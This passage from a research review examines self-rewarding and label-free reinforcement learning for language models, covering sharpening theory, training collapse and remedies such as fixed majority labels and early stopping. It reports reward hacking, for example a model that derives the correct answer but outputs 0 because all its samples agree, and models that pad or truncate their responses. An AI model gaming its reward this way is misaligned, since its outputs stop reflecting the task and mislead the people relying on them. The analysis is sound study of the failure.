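ignoring logarithmic factors in n and κ₀. Here |Π| is the number of policies the training can choose from. Failure means that the new model gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less. When κ₀ is about as large as n, one round can't be relied on.

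For T rounds, they prove an upper limit on the share of prompts where the top response has a probability of 1 − δ or less. Again ignoring logarithmic factors, it is of order

1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

The number c is the lowest probability the model gives its top response on any prompt in any round. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the factor 1/√n, and the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

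Their definitions make this conclusion weaker than it sounds. Because c also covers the starting model, κ₀ is at most 1/c, and the term that fades is never larger than the term that remains. Adding rounds without changing c can therefore at most halve the bracket. A diffuse starting model also makes c small, which keeps the remaining term large.

More importantly, the error in these theorems measures whether the model concentrates on its own favourite response, regardless of what people prefer. A model that always gives the same wrong answer therefore has an error of zero. With exact updates at τ = 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong, and the order of the answers never changes. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim to fit an outside preference, but the later rounds use the same reward. Their theory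 also leaves out the written scoring standard that Yuan and colleagues gave their self-rewarding models. That standard can rank responses differently from the model's probabilities.

### When reward rises and accuracy falls

On mathematics problems, researchers can compare a model's reward for its own answers with their actual accuracy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math 7B answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the responses that agreed with the most common answer. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on new problems as one trained with the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, its performance peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the final performance of a model trained with the correct answers, then got much worse.

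The model's reward jumped as its accuracy fell. Its responses had become nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter model. Asked how much sugar a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses received full reward because all the model's samples agreed on 0.

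He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with five kinds of self-generated reward on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Even with the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after around 1,000 steps. How it collapsed depended on the reward. A reward that multiplies token probabilities favours short responses, so answers became too brief. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led the model to pad its answers with repeated text. A judge that favours detail can also lengthen responses, which may be why Mistral wrote answers five times as long after training on GPT-4o's scores.

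The early gains fit the theory of sharpening. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time on seven questions out of ten, and 20% of the time on the other three, where a wrong answer is more common. Its average accuracy is 48%. If it learns to always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it always gets the other three questions wrong. He et al. prove that rewarding the majority answer leads to this result, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a similar proposition. When He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a reward for low uncertainty, its main answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

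This proof doesn't explain the later collapse, because it assumes that each question keeps the same majority answer. Accuracy should then level off, but the model that answered 0 to everything had abandoned its earlier majority answers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to how training on one problem affects the others. With N problems, the rate of sharpening on each one is proportional to 1/N, but a tendency shared by all of them grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. With a larger training set, the shared tendency can therefore outpace sharpening on individual problems. Removing this shared direction prevented collapse, and adding it back caused collapse again.

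He and colleagues' results fit this account. With 600 training steps in every run, the model stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems and collapsed on 512 or more. Effects between problems can also help. In one test, the model improved on two mathematics competitions even though almost all of the 32 training problems had wrong majority answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled, and notes that gains can also come from spurious rewards or from contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data.

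### What delays or prevents collapse

Several remedies need no correct answers. In one, Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed throughout training, so the model could no longer earn a reward by agreeing with itself on a new answer. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as one trained with updated labels, but errors in the original votes remained in the labels.

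They also trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, chosen without labels by picking those on which the model's answers agreed most. This delayed reward hacking considerably, and over three passes through the data the model reached about the same level as one trained with correct answers on the full set. *Co-rewarding* (2025) checks agreement across reworded versions of the same question. Its voting accuracy stayed stable in runs where that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply, although a model with a misconception can still give the same wrong answer to every version.

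Combining several ways of judging can also help. Song and colleagues kept only responses that passed three different checks by the same model. For Qwen-2 72B, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 when the checks were used separately. According to Fu and colleagues, CREAM, a 2025 method for self-rewarding models, instead regularises the DPO rewards so that they stay more consistent from one round to the next.

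A few outside labels can reveal mistakes that the model makes consistently. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the labels only to decide when to stop training. They stopped when accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the model kept almost all its gains.

Song and colleagues point out that a small labelled set can make even a usually wrong judge useful. If the judge picks the worse response in 70% of mixed pairs, a developer who discovers this can choose the response it rejects instead, which gives the same 60% accuracy as in the first example.

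He and colleagues also suggest using the collapse as a test, because models that train longer on their own majority answers before collapsing tend to gain more from later training with correct answers. They found this with seven models and estimate that the test takes less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, and measuring that requires correct answers.

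### When only people can say what is better

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with one correct answer. Essays, by contrast, have no final answers to count in a vote. He and colleagues explicitly exclude general self-rewarding methods from their study.

A model can still vote on which of two essays is better, but this may not work as well. When Liang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter judge on its own majority verdicts, its accuracy on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, fell from 78.8% to 74.2%. ConsistRM, which also uses earlier verdicts and gives no reward on a pair when the current and earlier verdicts cancel out, reached 79.1%. The comparison suggests that filtering can prevent a loss of accuracy on such questions, though here the gain over the starting model was only 0.3 percentage points.

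Whether judging is easier than writing also depends on what the judge has to know. A model can check an essay for contradictions or missing points more easily than it can write a good one. But judging whether readers would find a joke funny or a reply too blunt depends partly on knowing facts about people, and the trivia results suggest that a model can't recover a missing fact by checking its own answers. If the model lacks those facts, sharpening would make it more confident in its existing guess about what people like.

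Early stopping also takes more human labelling when there are no correct answers to check against. The same 174 mathematics problems can test every version of a model, because their answers don't change. A preference label applies only to the two responses that someone compared, so each new version needs new comparisons. If people compare 500 responses from the current model with 500 from an earlier one, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.2 percentage points. That would usually reveal a drop to 45%, but not one to 49%.
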